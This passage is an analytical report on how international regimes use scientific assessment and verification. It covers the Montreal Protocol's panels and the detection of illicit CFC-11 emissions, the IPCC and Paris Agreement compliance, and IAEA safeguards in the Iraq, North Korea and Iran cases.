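The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, lets its members check on one another and gives them leverage over countries that stay outside it. Members also take advice from panels of scientists who cannot punish anyone. The IPCC, which has advised governments on climate change since 1988, has no more power than those panels. Yet countries have almost stopped making the main ozone-depleting chemicals, while greenhouse gas emissions were still rising in 2024.

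### How ozone science leads to new rules

Ozone in the stratosphere shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and the gases drifted upward and released chlorine, which destroys ozone. The 1987 text required members only to halve their production and consumption of CFCs, but it also told them to keep reconsidering. Article 6 obliges the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. One panel covers atmospheric science, another environmental effects, and another technology and economics. They report before the annual meetings at which the parties consider changes, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) explains. (NOAA is the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere.)

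The parties can add a new chemical by amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If the treaty already covers the chemical, they can tighten the limits by "adjustment". An adjustment needs a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties normally decide by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it.

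The table pairs the scientific panel's first nine assessments with the revisions that followed within two years.

| Assessment | Revision of the treaty |
|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 |
| 2002 | None |
| 2006 | Montreal, 2007 |
| 2010 | None |
| 2014 | Kigali, 2016 |
| 2018 | None |

The London meeting replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the Copenhagen meeting brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs barely affect ozone but strongly warm the climate.

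These dates cannot show that the assessments caused the revisions. Better evidence comes from 1988, when a separate group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont had previously resisted deep cuts, but it was also developing substitutes and could expect regulation to create a market for them. The science therefore probably affected the timing of its decision more than the decision itself.

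About 230 scientists from 30 countries helped prepare and review the 2022 assessment. The parties set its terms of reference but did not edit its findings. Seventy-four people, mainly authors, reviewers and invited experts, met in Geneva and approved the executive summary line by line.

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere responds slowly because some CFCs last more than a century. Total chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by only 11.5 percent from its 1993 peak to 2020. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A single year can give a misleading picture of the recovery. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest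 in 48 years because of an unusually strong polar vortex. It would have been one to two million square miles larger with chlorine and bromine at their 2000 levels.

### Money, trade limits and a lenient committee

Science alone would not have persuaded poor countries to join, because they had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also received later deadlines. The ban on trading CFCs with non-members gave countries another reason to join and seems to have influenced South Korea, whose exporters stood to lose markets. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) calls the Protocol one of the rare treaties that every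 country has ratified, which means the trade ban no longer excludes anyone.

When a party misses a target, a ten-member Implementation Committee usually asks for an explanation and a plan for getting back on schedule. It can recommend help from the Fund or a warning. It can also recommend that the parties suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including trade rights. The regime therefore has enforcement power in the strict sense, though it has relied much more on help.

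Russia tested this approach in 1995, when it said it could not end CFC production by the 1996 deadline. The parties limited its exports despite its objections and made international assistance depend on progress and reporting. Donor countries then paid to close the remaining factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that incapacity causes many breaches. But the help was conditional, and Russia needed both the money and access to export markets.

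The Fund's budget also shows how far governments will follow expert advice when it costs them money. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. Nearly half of the agreed sum is unspent money from earlier years. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* puts the previous three-year budget at just under $1 billion.

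Even so, the treaty changes what countries do. Almost all parties have met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, and world production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some of the fall may come from national rules that governments would have passed anyway.

### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is a gas that factories used mainly to make insulating foam. Developing countries, which had the latest deadline, had to phase it out by 2010, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam was still leaking the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

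The panels can estimate emissions without visiting a factory. The atmosphere held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about a fiftieth of that, or some 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been about 60,000 tonnes.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the decline in CFC-11 concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Using a simple model, they estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes. Their more detailed modelling indicated that changes in air circulation might explain up to half of this apparent rise. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres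 had also grown by 50 percent, and CFC-11 had begun to arrive at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii along with other industrial pollutants. The most likely explanation was new, secret production somewhere in eastern Asia.

None of this had appeared in countries' own production reports. The evidence came from remote stations, which a cheating producer could not influence. But it was published about five years after the rise began. In the earlier example of a repeated game, a five-year delay was just long enough to make cheating worthwhile.

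Matthew Rigby and colleagues then looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations at these stations jumped when the wind blew from a region with hidden production, and a model of the winds could trace the air back. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, so roughly half of the new emissions might have come from somewhere else. The two stations could not detect emissions from western China, and much of the world had no suitable station.

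Atmospheric measurements can trace emissions to a province but seldom to a factory. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, filled in some of the missing detail by reporting that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. Foam makers told its investigators that the banned gas was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The parties never formally declared China in breach. In late 2018 they asked the panels for more analysis and asked any country with relevant information to share it. Meanwhile, China inspected foam makers nationwide and closed illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a company for using CFC-11 and sent its manager to prison. Chinese authorities imposed all the punishments in this case under Chinese law.

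In *Nature* in 2021, Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the average for 2008–2012. In another *Nature* paper that year, Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level. According to NOAA, the illegal production is likely to delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years and of global ozone by about one.

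The 2018 paper probably did not cause the whole fall in CFC-11 emissions. Park and colleagues also tracked CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, and carbon tetrachloride, which they use to make CFC-11. Emissions of both fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Before then, China had begun a broad campaign against small polluting factories, and this may have closed some of the producers. Publication probably sped up the end of the trade and made a revival harder.

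China also had little reason to protect the culprits. They were small firms breaking national law, and the government gained no strategic benefit from cheap foam. It had accepted money from the Multilateral Fund to end CFC production, and its reputation within the treaty was at stake. Detection worked because the government was willing and able to act on the news. The case is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the government had been running the factories itself.

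The 2022 assessment attributes 60 percent of the global decline after 2018 to eastern China, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points. The unlocated share is therefore about 40 percent, but could be from 10 to 70 percent. The panel also could not determine whether all of the unexpected emissions had stopped.

### Findings that governments have been slower to act on

HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make another refrigerant. The figures that countries report, together with estimates of how much factories destroy, imply emissions of 2,200 tonnes in 2019. Atmospheric measurements imply 17,200 tonnes, nearly eight times as much. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking the scientific panel for further analysis. The gap is proportionally larger than the CFC-11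 discrepancy ever was, but nobody has yet traced most of it to a particular place.

A different problem comes from the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators allowed this use because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. It projected that emissions connected with this use would reach 3.6 percent of the amount produced between 2024 and 2100, which could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. That delay would be longer than the one from illegal CFC-11, even though these emissions break no rule.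 The parties postponed a decision on the subject at their November 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

The measurements are also at risk, and a treaty that depends on detection can weaken if nobody replaces the instruments. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that scientists are losing the ability to track the long-term recovery. In November 2026, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

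### How the IPCC writes its reports

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. The authors assess published studies and write successive drafts, which go first to experts and then to both experts and governments for review. The special report on 1.5°C of warming, published in October 2018, had 91 authors, who dealt with about 42,000 review comments. The ozone panel handled about 3,500 for its 2022 assessment.

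At the end, delegates from the member governments meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates must reach consensus on every sentence. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but governments can still block or soften a true statement. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, because developing countries feared that negotiators would use the grouping to assign them new duties. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept without editing.

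This arrangement slows the work but makes it harder for a government to disown the result. At the 2018 climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the 1.5°C report, yet they had all taken part in approving its summary. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that IPCC assessment cycles take six to seven years and that approvals have become harder as climate change has grown more political. (The UN's AI panel is supposed to report annually.) In February 2025 governments could not even agree on a timetable for the next set of reports.

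### What the climate reports have changed

The 1.5°C report had an unusually direct effect on national targets. It found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. Within days the British government asked its independent climate advisers whether the country should tighten its target of an 80 percent cut. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament adopted that target in June 2019. New Zealand copied its methane target almost directly from the report, whose scenarios had agricultural methane falling by 24 to 47 percent by 2050. The country's 2019 law required its methane from livestock and waste to fall by the same percentages. In October 2025, however, a later government announced that it would lower the range to 14 to 24 percent, which the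 IPCC had no power to prevent.

Courts have made some of the IPCC's findings binding within single countries. In the *Urgenda* case, Dutch judges relied on a 2007 IPCC report indicating that rich countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for a cut of at least 25 percent. The government closed an Amsterdam coal power station about five years early and narrowly met the target, with help from the pandemic and a mild winter. Germany's Constitutional Court used a national carbon budget derived from IPCC figures when it ruled in 2021 that the climate law left too much of the burden to later generations. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

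In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, a figure close to the one in the 1.5°C report. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to reduce emissions but found no agreed scientific basis for applying a global percentage to one company.

These are real changes in conduct, but they all depended on national courts or parliaments independent enough to act, so similar changes are possible only in certain countries. The changes also have only a small effect on world emissions.

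### The Paris Agreement and its committee

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target and must submit a new one every five years. The country must pursue measures to achieve the target, but the agreement does not oblige it to succeed. Article 15 creates a committee of twelve experts to encourage compliance and requires it to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive".

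The committee can open a case on its own when a country fails to submit a target or a required report. It needs the country's consent to look into reports that are seriously and persistently inconsistent with the rules. It cannot judge whether a target is ambitious enough. Its options are to talk with the government, help it find funding or expertise, recommend an action plan and, when documents are missing, publish a finding that the country has not done what it should.

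Governments chose this design after trying a stricter one. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries and had a committee with an enforcement branch. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period and could lose the right to sell emission permits. Canada was far above its limit and withdrew in 2011, before any penalty could apply. Its environment minister said staying in would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries outside it, so Canada lost very little by leaving. Penalties can drive members out of a treaty if non-members face none, which is a reason to doubt that adding fines to the Paris Agreement would help much.

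Under the voluntary approach, countries' pledges have been too small and often late. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026), the Japanese edition of its report on the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, describes the combined pledges as far short of what the Paris goal requires. Most countries had submitted theirs late, and a few had not submitted them at all. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, global emissions rose by 2.3 percent in 2024, to the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If every country kept its pledge, emissions in 2035 would be about 15 percent below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of about 35 percent, and limiting it to 1.5°C requires about 55 percent.

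The same report projects warming this century of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries meet their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. Projections at the time of the Paris conference were 3 to 3.5°C. Some of this improvement must come from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, though national targets and subsidies helped lower their prices. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

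### The climate opinion of the International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it in 2023, after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. All the judges agreed that states have legal duties to protect the climate, both under the climate treaties and under customary law, which applies even to countries outside those treaties. The court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that countries had agreed on.

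According to the opinion, governments have less freedom to choose their climate targets than they believed they had kept in the Paris Agreement. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the agreement's goal. A state that fails to act with due diligence commits a wrongful act, and granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels can count as such a failure. Injured states may be entitled to compensation if they can prove that the breach caused their losses.

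Other courts have started to use this reasoning. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration in the Barents Sea. It held that a government must assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas before approving extraction, but found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change, and ordered the government to set binding national emission targets. The opinion was one of several authorities before the judges, and human rights law already gave them grounds for such an order.

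The opinion will have the most influence where domestic courts can already compel their governments. The ICJ can hear a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. The United States had already given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, and it left later that month. Neither treaty penalises a country for leaving. The IPCC can continue without the United States, and American scientists can still contribute if someone other than the federal government nominates and funds them, but the panel loses US funding and the support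 of federal agencies.

The Montreal Protocol was not on Trump's list. Two of the four co-chairs of the ozone panel's next assessment work for American federal agencies, David Fahey at NOAA and Kenneth Jucks at NASA, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The administration that left the IPCC still helps to lead the equivalent body for ozone. General hostility to international science cannot explain why it treats the two bodies differently. The cost of acting on their advice is a more likely reason.

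### Why ozone went better

The benefits of protecting the ozone layer far exceeded the costs. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares official estimates for the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been around $1.4 trillion. In terms of the earlier game, the United States did better by being careful whatever anyone else did, so it faced no dilemma. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein's sources estimated costs of $325 billion and American benefits of $12 billion. Those climate figures are old, leave out benefits to other countries and are probably much too low on damage, but governments negotiated with numbers like these in mind.

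Protecting the ozone layer was cheap largely because industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals in most uses without changing how people lived. Fossil fuels were harder to replace because they supplied most of the world's energy, but that difference has narrowed. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 percent of the new renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Emissions are still high partly because existing power stations, vehicles and steelworks last for decades, and partly because the owners of fossil fuel reserves would lose money if the world stopped buying them.

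The small number of producers mattered too. Regulators could reach most of the CFC supply through a few chemical companies, and several of those companies expected to sell the replacements. Almost every business and household, by contrast, emits carbon dioxide. But small workshops can take up production after the large firms stop, as happened with CFC-11.

Money and trade limits helped turn a good deal for rich countries into a treaty that everyone joined. Rich countries could afford the money because the task was small. The Multilateral Fund's new budget is about $230 million a year. By comparison, rich countries promised in 2024 to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in developing countries, and many recipients called that inadequate. Trade limits were easy to apply to a few chemicals and to products like refrigerators, but similar limits to protect the climate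 would affect nearly everything countries sell. The European Union has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement, and unilateral trade measures of this kind were among the most disputed subjects at the Belém conference.

A scientific panel could not have supplied the money or the trade limits, or reduced the number of producers. It could affect the perceived harm of doing nothing, and both panels did. The ozone regime had an advantage in finding substitutes because its technology panel included engineers from the industries that used CFCs. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these experts contributed as much as the atmospheric scientists, because they found alternatives faster than negotiators had expected and so made stricter limits acceptable. The IPCC also assesses technology, but it reviews published studies and does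 not help individual industries solve their problems.

The difference in how the panels approve their summaries probably matters less. Governments can weaken an IPCC summary, but its main message has been clear for decades. Governments that wanted to act have had enough evidence, and a stronger summary would not have made it cheaper to close a coal mine.

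## The IAEA and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

Scientists can detect ozone-depleting gases from outside the country that releases them, but a government can hide a nuclear weapons programme in ordinary-looking buildings, so checking for one usually means going inside. The IAEA sends inspectors to do this, accounts for nuclear material and reports its findings. It can do very little to punish anyone, though people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have the nuclear regime in mind as a model of international enforcement. Any serious penalty comes from the UN Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

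### The bargain and who upholds it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA uses accounting, inspections and monitoring to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, these countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. The treaty contains no penalties, and a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

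The IAEA was founded in 1957 under its own Statute. Its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, approves safeguards agreements and supervises inspections, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024). Board members vote as representatives of their governments.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors and Director General | Account for material, inspect, report | Need the state to let them in |
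| IAEA Board of Governors | Find non-compliance, demand a remedy, cut nuclear assistance, refer the case | Cannot restrict a state's general trade or finance |
| UN Security Council | Order all countries to apply sanctions, authorise force | Any of the five permanent members can veto |
| States acting alone | Stop trade, loans, arms sales or protection; some have used force | Cannot oblige other states to join in |

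The IAEA does have enforcement power in the strict sense, much as CERN does. According to Fisher's (2023) summary of the Statute, the Board may suspend or end nuclear assistance if a state fails to correct a breach. The Board can also ask for equipment back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. The Board stopped most of its aid to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007 the Board halted 22 of 55 aid projects in Iran, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A government that wants a bomb enough to cheat is unlikely to give it up to keep receiving training courses and laboratory equipment.

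### How inspectors check a country

An NPT member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. At each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they measure.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

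Accounting alone is not precise enough for large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the books could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if no one has taken any. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. They should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). When the cameras and visits stop, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge. It then has to find and measure all the material again, and may never establish what happened in between.

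### From an anomaly to a sanction

A case usually starts with something that does not fit a state's declaration, such as uranium particles on a swab from a site where the state reported no nuclear work. The IAEA began investigating such traces in Iran in 2018, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). Inspectors ask for an explanation, take more samples and compare the answers with other evidence.

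Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who conclude that a state has broken its obligations should report this to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board should then call on the state to correct the breach and report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes that the Board can take its steps together or in sequence.

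The Board can refer a case if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. Otherwise, a state that obstructs inspectors would benefit from the lack of evidence.

The Security Council has no duty to act on the reports it receives. Sanctions need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

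Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but governments have treated this as a choice. In November 2003 the United States wanted to send Iran's case to the Security Council, but European governments disagreed (PBS, 2003). A year later South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. This leniency was defensible because South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were trivial, but its alliance with the United States also helped.

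By 2022 there had been only six cases of formal non-compliance, according to VCDNP's *Diversion and non-compliance* (2022), from a research centre in Vienna.

| State | Year of finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | The Council had already imposed sanctions and ordered disarmament |
| Romania | 1992 | No penalty; a new government had itself disclosed the old regime's work |
| North Korea | 1993 | The Council urged it to comply, and first imposed nuclear sanctions in 2006 |
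| Libya | 2004 | No penalty; Libya had already agreed with the United States and Britain to disarm |
| Iran | 2005 | Council sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | No Council action; Russia and China opposed it |

Only in Iran's case did a Board finding lead to new UN sanctions within two years.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was an early member of the NPT. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other Tuwaitha buildings, which the inspectors had no right to search.

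The programme came to light only because Iraq lost a war. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere, with a near-total trade embargo to stay in place until it complied. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. By 1998 the inspectors had destroyed or removed the equipment and material they knew of, and the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce weapons material in significant amounts.

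Inspections backed by military defeat and an embargo disarmed Iraq. But the United States, the government most concerned about Iraqi weapons, later disregarded the inspectors. In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month, and its own investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

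The discovery of 1991 led the IAEA to change its methods. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and take environmental samples. The IAEA can usually vouch only for declared material in a state without the protocol, but where the protocol is in force it can look for undeclared work and may eventually conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use.

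More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, including most countries with large nuclear industries. But it is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt have long declined it. A government that plans to cheat has an obvious reason to refuse, although doing so may attract suspicion.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Within months, the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that this was false. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The IAEA's samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

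In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste. It was using its rarely used power to carry out special inspections, which can go beyond the sites a country has declared. Board members saw American satellite photographs of the two sites. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

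The following year North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing the site, then made a deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, and the United States and its partners promised fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal, an example of conditional access, probably held back North Korea's plutonium production more than anything the Board or the Council did.

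The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Board referred the case again, and the Council again imposed nothing. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the Board's first finding. Five further tests followed by 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

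Fred Iklé's question about what happens after detection applies well to North Korea. Inspectors caught the country early, when it had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs. But its artillery could reach Seoul, so attacking it risked a terrible war, and China did not want sanctions that might bring down a neighbouring government. North Korea could reasonably expect to survive whatever other states were prepared to do.

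### Iran from the first referral to the 2015 deal

An Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline notes. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, cooperate with inspectors and ratify the Additional Protocol, but Iran ignored most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

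Individual governments imposed the heaviest costs on Iran. The United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they did business with Iran, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. UN resolutions made these measures easier to justify, and the IAEA's reports helped win support for the resolutions, but neither the UN nor the IAEA could have done this much damage on its own.

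In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with six powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

The Council's resolution endorsing the deal gave the inspectors an unusual role. It asked the IAEA to report once it had verified that Iran had taken the agreed steps (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The UN sanctions would end when the Council received that report, without another vote, and this happened in January 2016. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to keep its side, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep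 them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions on their own. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, much as the WTO's rules on disputes do.

The arrangement worked as intended for about two years. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60 percent. The IAEA could certify that Iran had earned relief from sanctions, but it could not make the United States continue to provide it.

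### The attacks and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, according to the resolution, quoted in Saudi Gazette. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the Board's vote can hardly have caused the attack. Iran nevertheless accused the agency of helping to justify the attack and passed a law suspending cooperation.

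In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the complaint procedure in the 2015 resolution. UN sanctions returned on 28 September over the objections of Russia and China, which called the move invalid. The reversed veto had worked legally, but the sanctions depend on the states that apply them, and Russia and China, both large trading partners of Iran, do not recognise them. The sanctions also have not led Iran to reopen its bombed sites.

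The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and starting a much longer war. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China, two of the three states that voted no, can veto it. The referral came eight years after the first questions about the uranium traces.

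### What inspectors can see in late 2026

Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). They were there from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors learn nothing there about the material that worries other governments most.

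The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is still at one site, but it cannot check. It also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning.

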